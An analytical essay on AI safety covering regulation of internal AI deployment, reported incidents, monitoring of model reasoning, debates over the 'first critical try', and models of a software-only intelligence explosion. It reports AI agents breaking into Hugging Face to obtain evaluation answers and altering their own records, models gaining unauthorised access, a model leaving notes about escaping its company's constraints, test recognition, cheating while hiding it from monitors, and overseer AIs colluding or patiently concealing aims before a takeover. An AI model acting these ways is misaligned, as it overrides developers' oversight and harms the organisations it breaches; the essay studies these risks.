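Regulation also focuses mostly on released products. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how American and European rules in 2025 treated systems that companies use internally, and identified three gaps. The rules are often ambiguous about whether they cover internal systems. Compliance checks happen at particular moments, although internal systems keep changing. And regulators know far less than the company does, so they may not realise there is anything to examine.

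American state laws on frontier AI address this only a little. Transformer notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use but set no minimum standard. California's developers send regular summaries to a state office, where one adviser reviews them, and the public doesn't see them. One legal commentator thought that even the Hugging Face incident would not have been reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. If that is right, the reporting threshold is so high that regulators would learn mainly from disasters instead of early warnings.

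Voluntary disclosure has some advantages. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, worries that companies will hide their failures if reporting them brings automatic punishment. OpenAI's detailed disclosures in July and September set off a series of similar admissions elsewhere. One company's lesson can evidently reach another within days of being published. Nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests dating back to April.

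But Hugging Face was the first to make its own break-in public, so that case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have disclosed unprompted. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) objects that developers still decide how to disclose incidents and what outside researchers and officials find out. A sensible compromise would require prompt reporting of minor incidents and punish concealment more heavily than the failure itself.

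Regulators would also need to know what to ask for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for this. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with employees. Automation could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work for people to check, and researchers who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

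Their list includes how often AI systems subvert the research process, how often companies let AI make high-stakes decisions, and how many defects human reviewers miss. For several of these, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would have helped in 2026, because a count of incidents per thousand hours of agent work would have shown whether failures were becoming more common or AI was simply doing more work. The published cases don't show which.

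Outside evaluators may fill part of the gap sooner than governments. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will see selected unreleased models and records of flagged behaviour, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These are better sources of evidence than public use of an older model, but access still depends on OpenAI's consent.

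### Weaker signals

Some evidence already supports Bowman's worry that models will recognise tests. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so part of its good conduct seems to have depended on those representations.

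By February 2026, Apollo Research had seen so much of this awareness in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. It had found no serious misalignment but didn't think its results would be much evidence either way without substantial further work. The 13% covers only cases in which a model mentions its suspicion, so it is a minimum, and a lower figure for a later model wouldn't necessarily mean that the model was suspicious less often.

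AI agents that know they are being tested don't always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to an evaluation they were taking. This is almost reassuring for developers, because it means tests still elicit bad behaviour.

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to this reasoning caught 95% of a set of cheating attempts on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. But when they penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it. The method works as long as developers don't train models, deliberately or by accident, to leave such thoughts out of their written reasoning.

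This advantage seems to be shrinking. Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that, for this reason, OpenAI wants the first of its proposed capability thresholds to prioritize monitorability. According to Transformer, Reuters reported that one internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for its future versions, about escaping the company's constraints.

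OpenAI's newer monitoring relies less on what a model writes. Its first layer looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, and other models then review the model's reasoning and actions. The September alert suggests this combination currently works. It is unknown whether it would still work on a model that had learned to avoid those patterns, and OpenAI might find out only after the monitoring had missed something.

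### Inferring from failures that everyone survived

One case is enough to prove that pre-release tests miss important behaviour, and there are now several. These cases also show that a developer can find a fault, stop expensive work and improve its defences within weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about how dangerous the next failure will be.

Suppose that every incident had the same independent probability *p* of being catastrophic. After *n* incidents without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05. For the five cases in the table, that limit is 45%. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If all 80 were real and independent, the limit would fall to about 3.7%, which is still worryingly high for a company that runs more agents every month.

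The calculation is also too generous because it relies on future incidents resembling past ones. Each generation of models is more capable than the last, and a break-in that was embarrassing in July could be disastrous with a model that is better at staying hidden. The known cases are not a random sample either, because a group of agents that hid its actions successfully would not be counted. The Hugging Face agents tried to alter their own records but left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what they had done.

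## The first critical try: failures that later correction cannot reach

OpenAI could pause, investigate and rebuild after each of its failures because none of them had put its models in control. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a failure that would leave nobody able to do this. His "first critical try" is the first time people run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. If that AI is misaligned, he argues, it kills everyone, so there is no second try. He counts an AI as dangerous if, for example, it could get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble lethal nanotechnology, or could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

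Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that did one enormous, useful job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people would work out alignment within about a century if they had unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the periods on either side of the line "Before" and "After" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, they write that developers must align an AI Before it is able to kill them or resist their efforts, and that the alignment must still hold After. A reader copied this passage into the comments under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI.

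The argument has three premises:

1. At some level of capability, an AI or a group of AIs could overpower the people overseeing it.
2. Behaviour below that level is weak evidence of behaviour above it.
3. After a failure above that level, nobody is in a position to correct it.

None of them requires AI to improve suddenly. Yudkowsky (2026) makes this point with the history of engineering in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The leak was gradual, and NASA had experience from earlier probes, results from ground tests and an excellent knowledge of the physics, but engineers could do nothing after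 the failure.

The example shows that a smooth process can end in an irreversible failure, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Barak complains that the book discusses accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not all the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely.

### Whether there is a line to cross

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an unfavourable review of the book, grants that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for us to live well would be "game over". The reviewer complains that the book doesn't defend its other assumptions enough.

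The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), defines the line by what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four kinds:

- *Unilateral:* one AI agent could take over without help from other AIs.
- *Coordination:* a group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to work together.
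- *Short-term correlation:* people would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even without cooperating.
- *Long-term correlation:* the same would happen if they did so over a long period, which gives people more time to notice and correct each case.

Carlsmith thinks the world could avoid the unilateral kind by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist any single AI. The coordination kind is harder to avoid, because the best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent AI, and relying on AIs for defence gives them more and more power. Barak dislikes treating takeover as a single event, since models will probably become dangerous in hacking and in biology at different times. But he accepts that once AI is deeply integrated into infrastructure, models that all turned malicious at once could cause damage up to human extinction.

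So the first premise holds up well, although the line is probably blurry and may apply to many AIs together. Developers may also cross it without knowing.

The premise that nobody can correct a failure above the line is then true almost by definition. Carlsmith points out that this isn't alarming by itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also got the Moon landing right the first time, by practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones. How much to worry therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

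### Why good behaviour might not carry over

Yudkowsky's simplest argument, which he gave Christiano in 2021, is that an AI too weak to get away with misbehaving has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. You can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a thief also has good reason to repay it.

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) gives a different reason, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions given in English, lets designated characters switch it off, avoids stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master subjects far beyond its training, like physics and bioengineering. Its abilities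 carry over to the new subjects, but its willingness to be switched off doesn't.

Soares expects this asymmetry because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Training corrects an AI that reasons badly, because it gets wrong answers, but doesn't correct one that wants something slightly different from what its developers want and behaves identically in every test. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors entirely for passing on their genes, but when people became clever enough to pursue that goal deliberately, they invented contraception. He doesn't think the turn requires recursive self-improvement, because humans outstripped other animals without rewriting their own brains.

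Yudkowsky adds that some problems won't appear until AI is already dangerous. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. He supposes that this problem appears about as early as the average one, in which case around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. He gives no data for this estimate, and it may be weaker now that models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a crude form of the same problem. By his reasoning, about half of the problems would already be available for study, at least in crude form.

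The evolutionary analogy is the weakest part of the case. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape training on purpose. He thinks humans carefully bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely be friendly across the whole range of present human ability, though he expects the method to break down eventually, at a level very far beyond that. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also describes the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to assumptions about whether the AI acts alone or under supervision. Its conclusions are mostly pessimistic.

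### The case for near-misses

Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but says it doesn't follow that they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test their methods on them. Developers also keep training as AIs become more intelligent, so he sees no moment when alignment has to survive a single drastic leap. Against the worry that AIs will lie in wait, he argues that training constantly rewards impressive work, so an AI that hid its abilities would lose out to one that showed them. This argument is convincing about hidden abilities but less so about hidden aims, since an AI can do impressive work while hiding its aims.

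Some critics go further and conclude that continuous progress removes the problem. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, quotes the reviewer Collier as saying that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

Barak gives the fullest version of this view. He imagines a series of models, each a little more capable than the last and given more responsible work, first as an intern, then as a manager, then perhaps as the mayor of a town. For a final betrayal to come as a surprise, all the earlier models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. They would also have to care about helping a later generation take over. He finds that highly unlikely and expects failures to grow for years beforehand. If the outcome is bad, he thinks it will be because people had many chances to get it right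 and missed them all.

He adds that many copies of a model will be running, and some will get caught. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1% chance of giving itself away, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. But copies of one model share the same weights and are likely to reach the same conclusion about whether this is a good moment to act, so the true chance that none is caught could be far higher.

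One reply under Barak's post frames the disagreement in terms of a line before which people can observe a failure and learn from it, and after which "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition is gradual, lessons learned before the line still need to apply after it.

Another commenter explains how the near-misses could stop early. Suppose AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the clumsy schemers below the lower level. Just below it, they would miss many schemers and couldn't tell whether a remedy had stopped the scheming or made the model slightly better at hiding it.

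Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects fairly continuous progress but is still worried. Replying to Barak, he wrote that progress would be so fast that he didn't expect to see an AI scheme against its company, seize its data centre and get caught before there was an AI that could succeed. The 2026 incidents have gone somewhat better than he expected, and the Hugging Face break-in was the sort of growing but survivable failure Barak predicted. However, the agents involved weren't trying to take control of OpenAI.

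### Faults that training hides

When a developer trains against misbehaviour and it stops, the training may have removed the cause or only taught the model when not to show it. Bowman's loop of testing and retraining has this weakness. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that any detector of bad thoughts would have it too, because training against the detector selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In a small example from 2025, OpenAI punished a model for thinking about cheating, and the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Yudkowsky also expects patches made in safe conditions to fail later, because a cleverer system will think thoughts that the patches never covered.

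Christiano answers that developers can study in advance an AI's tendency to look more aligned than it is. They lose if they fail at that problem, but solving it lets them see the remaining problems and work on those too. This seems right, but it makes success depend heavily on a single skill, and developers must be able to judge how well they are doing at it without taking the model's good behaviour as proof. That is a good reason to keep some detection methods entirely out of training, so that at least one measure of misbehaviour hasn't influenced the behaviour it measures.

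Alignment could also carry over perfectly to a stronger model and still not be enough. One commenter under Barak's post imagines a model whose goals differ slightly from humanity's. While it is too weak to take over, pursuing those goals makes it vaguely helpful. A stronger model whose goals differ by exactly the same amount might be able to satisfy them better without us. Its behaviour would change because it has more options, and a developer that measured only how closely the model's goals matched humanity's would see no deterioration.

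### Asking weaker AIs to watch stronger ones

Christiano thinks AI will become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. People could check much of this work because, in almost any field, verifying an answer is much easier than producing one.

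Yudkowsky doubts that checking an AI's work will succeed when it matters most. If people could fully understand a plan's effects in advance, he argues, the AI behind it is weaker than they are in that field. AIs that check each other might also strike a deal. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips reviews it. The designer can offer to split the universe in return for approval.

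In Carlsmith's terms, using AIs B, C and D to restrain A can prevent A from having a unilateral advantage, but it may give the four of them a joint one. He suggests several ways to reduce this danger, including oversight tools that aren't agents, defences that are naturally stronger than the attacks, and cutting off channels AIs could use to communicate unnoticed. These look promising for systems somewhat above human level, but he considers them difficult for highly superintelligent ones.

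AI overseers can also be the point of failure. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update meant to protect the battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update. An alignment plan that depends on AI overseers has a similar weakness, because a fault in the overseers would disable the means of finding it.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post expects most of the difficulty to come at the handover, when people start relying on AIs to do the safety work. If those AIs work carefully and honestly, people may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. The handover then becomes a critical try itself, but this is an improvement because it involves AIs much closer to the ones people have already studied.

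### Ten small steps or two large ones

In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI ability runs from 0 for today's models to 100 for a superintelligence. An AI at 75 or more would probably succeed if it tried to overpower its overseers, but nobody knows that the threshold is 75. One developer goes from 0 to 100 in ten steps of 10 points, and another in two steps of 50.

| | Ten steps | Two steps |
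|---|---|---|
| Last safe system | 70 | 50 |
| First dangerous system | 80 | 100 |
| Distance between them | 10 points | 50 points |
| Earlier steps on which to check that lessons carried over | 7 | 1 |
| Distance if models above 45 can hide their aims | 40 points (from 40 to 80) | 100 points (from 0 to 100) |

The first developer is much better off. It has to extrapolate only a fifth as far, and it has had seven opportunities to see whether lessons from one system held for the next. If they held every time, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure at the next step is about 35%, using the same calculation as for OpenAI's incidents. For the second developer, which has had only one such opportunity, the limit is 95%. The second developer would also face new abilities, new ways to misbehave and a new need for oversight all at once.

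The table's last row shows the effect of concealment. The first developer still builds systems at 50, 60 and 70, but their good behaviour no longer reveals much about their aims, so the last observation the developer can trust is of the system at 40. It also can't safely use the system at 70 to watch the one at 80, because the most capable overseer it has reason to trust is the system at 40.

Small steps can still produce a near-miss if the AI is impatient. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 20% chance of success at capability level 70, 60% at 80 and 95% at 90. An AI that acts as soon as its chance reaches 10% will move at 70. This carries a one-in-five risk of catastrophe, but otherwise the developer survives with an extremely useful warning. An AI that waits for a 90% chance does nothing until 90, then succeeds 19 times out of 20. With two large steps, the chance of success is close to zero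 at 50 and close to 100% at 100, so both AIs wait at 50 and act at 100. Small steps therefore make a warning likely if the AI is impatient, but help very little if it is patient.

A developer could try to provoke the patient AI by making it overestimate its chances of success. A commenter under Barak's post was pessimistic about this idea, because if the trick adds five percentage points to the AI's estimate, an AI that waits for 99% acts when its real chance is 94%. A staged opportunity, in which the real chance is zero, would be much safer, provided the AI can't tell that it is staged. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes this harder.

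Whatever the size of their steps, both developers also need what they learned from earlier systems to hold for the first dangerous one. That system has a good chance of taking over, and none of the systems they safely observed did. Steps of a single point would shrink every other difference between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, but this difference would remain.

### Continuity or generalisation

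Most of this disagreement is about generalisation, or how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones. Kokotajlo and Barak both expect continuous progress but disagree about whether schemers will reveal themselves in time. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that there is a first critical try but disagree about how much people can learn before it. Several participants in the 2026 discussion also concluded that the dispute is about generalisation, and one added that Yudkowsky's new post contained nothing that would settle how much to expect. The alignment researcher Sam Marks said there that he expects some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe at each new level of capability, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially change that risk.

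Continuity matters more to Soares's argument, in which an AI's capabilities leap forward as its alignment fails. *AGI Ruin* also relies on rapid progress in places, since Yudkowsky expects a fast gain in capability to break many safeguards at once. If progress stays smooth, those parts of the case become much weaker, and developers have more systems to study and less far to extrapolate. Smooth progress still doesn't guarantee safety, because an AI could patiently hide its aims through every small step.

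Barak's conclusion that people will have many shots therefore depends both on continuity and on misaligned AIs being impatient or clumsy for most of the way. The second assumption fits the failures seen so far and seems more likely than not to hold for the next few generations of models, but it becomes less safe as models get better at planning and recognising tests. Researchers could measure how fast it is weakening by running Bowman's proposed test with deliberately misaligned models at several levels of capability and recording where their detection methods begin to miss them. These artificial models might be easier to catch than natural schemers, so a good result would be only mildly reassuring, while a bad one would be a strong reason to stop counting on near-misses.

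## How automated research could set off a software-only intelligence explosion

A developer that builds its systems in small steps still needs time to study each one before the next exists. Automated research could take that time away, most quickly by improving software, meaning everything in AI development except the chips: training data, algorithms, code and how a company runs its research. Developers can use a better algorithm almost as soon as they find it, whereas better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. In a software-only intelligence explosion, automated research on software dramatically speeds up AI progress without more or better chips.

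### The loop

The process starts when AI can do an AI researcher's job. The developer runs many copies, which look for ways to train and run models more efficiently. When they succeed, the same chips can run more copies or train a more capable model, and the larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement. Good computer chips already help engineers design better ones in a similar loop, but Chan and colleagues think this one would differ in how much of the work AI does. If AI did all of the work, every improvement would speed up the whole process.

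Automated researchers could far outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on attempts of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ, though the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an AI as good as a human expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI uses none of its computing power to serve customers.

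Twenty million automated researchers wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate each other's work and compete for the chips they need for experiments. More importantly, research usually gets harder as people find the easy ideas. AI progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Returns to research effort

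The simplest model of this contest has two quantities. *S* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from a given set of chips, and *R* is all the research effort so far:

*S* = *R*^*r*.

The exponent *r*, the returns to research effort, is the number of times *S* doubles when *R* doubles. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours asks whether *r* is at least 1, meaning whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms would at least double their quality if the number of chips stayed the same.

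Once AI does all the research, daily research effort is proportional to *S*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to supply it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(−(*r*−1)/*r*) times as long as the last.

The table applies this to three values of *r*. It starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent estimate of software progress that Chan and colleagues use.

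| *r* | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Efficiency after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 4.5, 5.4, 6.4, 7.6 | 10 times higher |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 16 times higher |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 4.5, 3.6, 2.8, 2.3 | 190 times higher |

Below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. Above 1, it keeps accelerating, and at 1.5 the doublings come so fast that efficiency becomes infinite after about 22 months. Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real process to do this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he treats such a date as the point by which the formula must have stopped describing reality. He also notes that such models cover growth in the amount of AI labour but not in its intelligence. He regards them as a rough lower bound, since AI could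 always put its effort into becoming more intelligent instead.

Chan and colleagues use a more general formula in their supplementary materials:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

Here *A* is software quality and *E* is the effective number of researchers, which is proportional to *A* after full automation. The exponent *λ* measures how much output rises when more researchers work at the same time, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio *r* is *λ*/*β*, and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−(*λ*−*β*)) times as long as the last. The simple model is the case where *λ* = 1.

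Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The 17-month figure depends on *λ* being 1.40, which is odd because it means that twice as many researchers working at once produce 2.6 times as much, while Chan and colleagues expect researchers to get in each other's way. Ord follows the usual practice in economics and assumes that *λ* is at most 1. If *r* stays at its average, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months when *λ* is 1 and about 44 months when *λ* is 0.5. Two people who agree that *r* is 1.4 can therefore disagree by more than two years about how long a developer would have.

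### How well anyone knows *r*

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in an article for Epoch AI. Their central values for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which the explosion would fizzle out.

The true value may be lower. Researchers made these software gains while computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains may have needed that growth. The transformer design, for example, helps much more when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. In a software-only explosion, the supply of chips would be roughly fixed, so such gains would be scarcer.

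There are also reasons to think it is higher. Most estimates leave out improvements to post-training and to the tools that help models act. They also assume that having more researchers can make up for lower ability, although many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each area, which could bias the result either way. Another weakness of all these models is that economists tested them on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would involve much faster growth.

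Chan and colleagues conclude, from evidence they call preliminary, that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. The central estimates reasonably support this, but given the uncertainty about the effect of a fixed chip supply, the conclusion is not much more likely than not to be right. Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Reaching the tenfold pace takes 8.5 doublings, so it is possible only if software can become at least 360 times more efficient.

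### Whether researchers can do without chips

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten large experiments a month. If its workforce grows from a thousand researchers to a million, it can still run only ten. The extra researchers can choose the experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, but if that doesn't help much, most of the new researchers add little. Economists would call research labour and computing power complements in this case, and substitutes if careful thinking could replace experiments.

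Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether computing power can substitute for researchers in AI research. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company uses about σ% more computing power per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is *r* > 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits total research effort. An explosion then requires ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, so that even a constant number of human researchers would produce one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

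They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing power from rental rates for AI chips. They analysed the data in two ways.

One version of the analysis treats raw computing power as the input to research. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee, and the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58. The two therefore look like strong substitutes, so a software-only intelligence explosion is possible.

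The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As models grew, the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

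The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the two ratios of research to training compute differ by a factor of 27. An error in this ratio would do little harm if it stayed constant over the years, but it could invalidate the results if it changed. The version based on large experiments is especially vulnerable to a changing error, because it in effect assumes that the number of such experiments a company could run never changed.

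Epoch AI's estimate is probably the best argument that compute will be the limit, since it suggests that developers already use most of their research chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that a shortage of experimental compute will hold research back, citing Whitfill and Wu's paper and the article that gave Chan and colleagues their optimistic values of *r*. More efficient algorithms don't remove the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute that experiments need and make the largest models more ambitious in the same proportion.

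Better extrapolation from small experiments might remove the compute bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and automated researchers could get better at it. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model treats this ability as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for 2014 to 2024 but may not hold when millions of AIs work on the problem.

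Developers could themselves find out much about how AI research progress depends on labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Slow parts of a fast process

Chan and colleagues name three other frictions: a shortage of data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time.

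Data is the least worrying bottleneck for AI research itself. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, but models can now learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the answer. An AI researcher can change some code, run it and see whether training needs less compute, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues capture this difference by separating narrow capabilities, which speed up AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate even if broad ones don't.

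Tasks that are hard to automate can end an acceleration early. Suppose two stages of training each account for half of its cost, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by almost half, so efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving until the other stage gets cheaper too. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with finding new model designs. Someone measuring progress during a growth spurt could mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

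Training runs, the clearest example of a process that takes time, can last three months or more. At the tenfold pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks, so the methods used at the start of a three-month run would be about a hundredth as efficient as the best available at the end. Developers could repeatedly update an existing model instead of starting again, or use their greater efficiency to shorten runs, but Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

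### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

The returns to research are the same ratio as *r*, except that effort includes computing power as well as labour. They set it at 1 because the best-known estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they think research effort has grown about as fast. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Based on past models, doubling efficiency seems to add about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point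 must raise it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using AI, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would require a gain of more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

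The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. One of the listed studies puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year when every part of development is included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, which the reported gains would already exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than it used to, in which case the same progress implies lower returns and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

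The calculation makes it fairly likely that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how close progress was to that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect each further point of capability to add more to research than earlier ones did, and they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon. In a METR note (2026), two of the co-authors reviewed the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

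A small group wrote much of this literature. Whitfill worked on the estimates of *r*, the study of compute and labour, and the calculation of the threshold. Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote both Chan's paper and the best-known forecast of an explosion's size. It is encouraging that they publish conflicting results, but the papers aren't independent confirmations of each other. The papers also all rely on scarce data, because almost nobody outside the companies knows how developers divide their research spending.

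### How large and how quick

A value of *r* above 1 means that progress accelerates, but doesn't show how far it will go. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and that there is about a 20% chance it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Their years of progress include the gains that normally come from extra chips, which the explosion would have to match through software alone. Any new chips that arrived in the meantime would add further progress.

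Their model has four main parameters: the initial speed-up when automated researchers start work, the distance to the limits of software, the losses from having many researchers work in parallel, and *r*. Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out the initial speed-up and starts at today's pace. If full automation immediately tripled the rate of progress, the 360-fold gain in efficiency would take about six months instead of 17. But if software were within a factor of ten of its limits, an *r* of 1.5 would produce only three or four quick doublings.

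Ord objects that the equations for accelerating progress treat improvement as continuous, whereas in practice an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. So progress can become infinite by a finite date only if the time for each round, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first successor took two years to build, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

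He thinks it very likely that the generation time has a minimum. He considers it plausible that progress speeds up as automation shortens the generation time, settles into a steady but much faster exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off. A minimum rules out infinitely fast progress, but the faster progress could still be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times faster and never accelerated again, every year would still bring a decade of progress.

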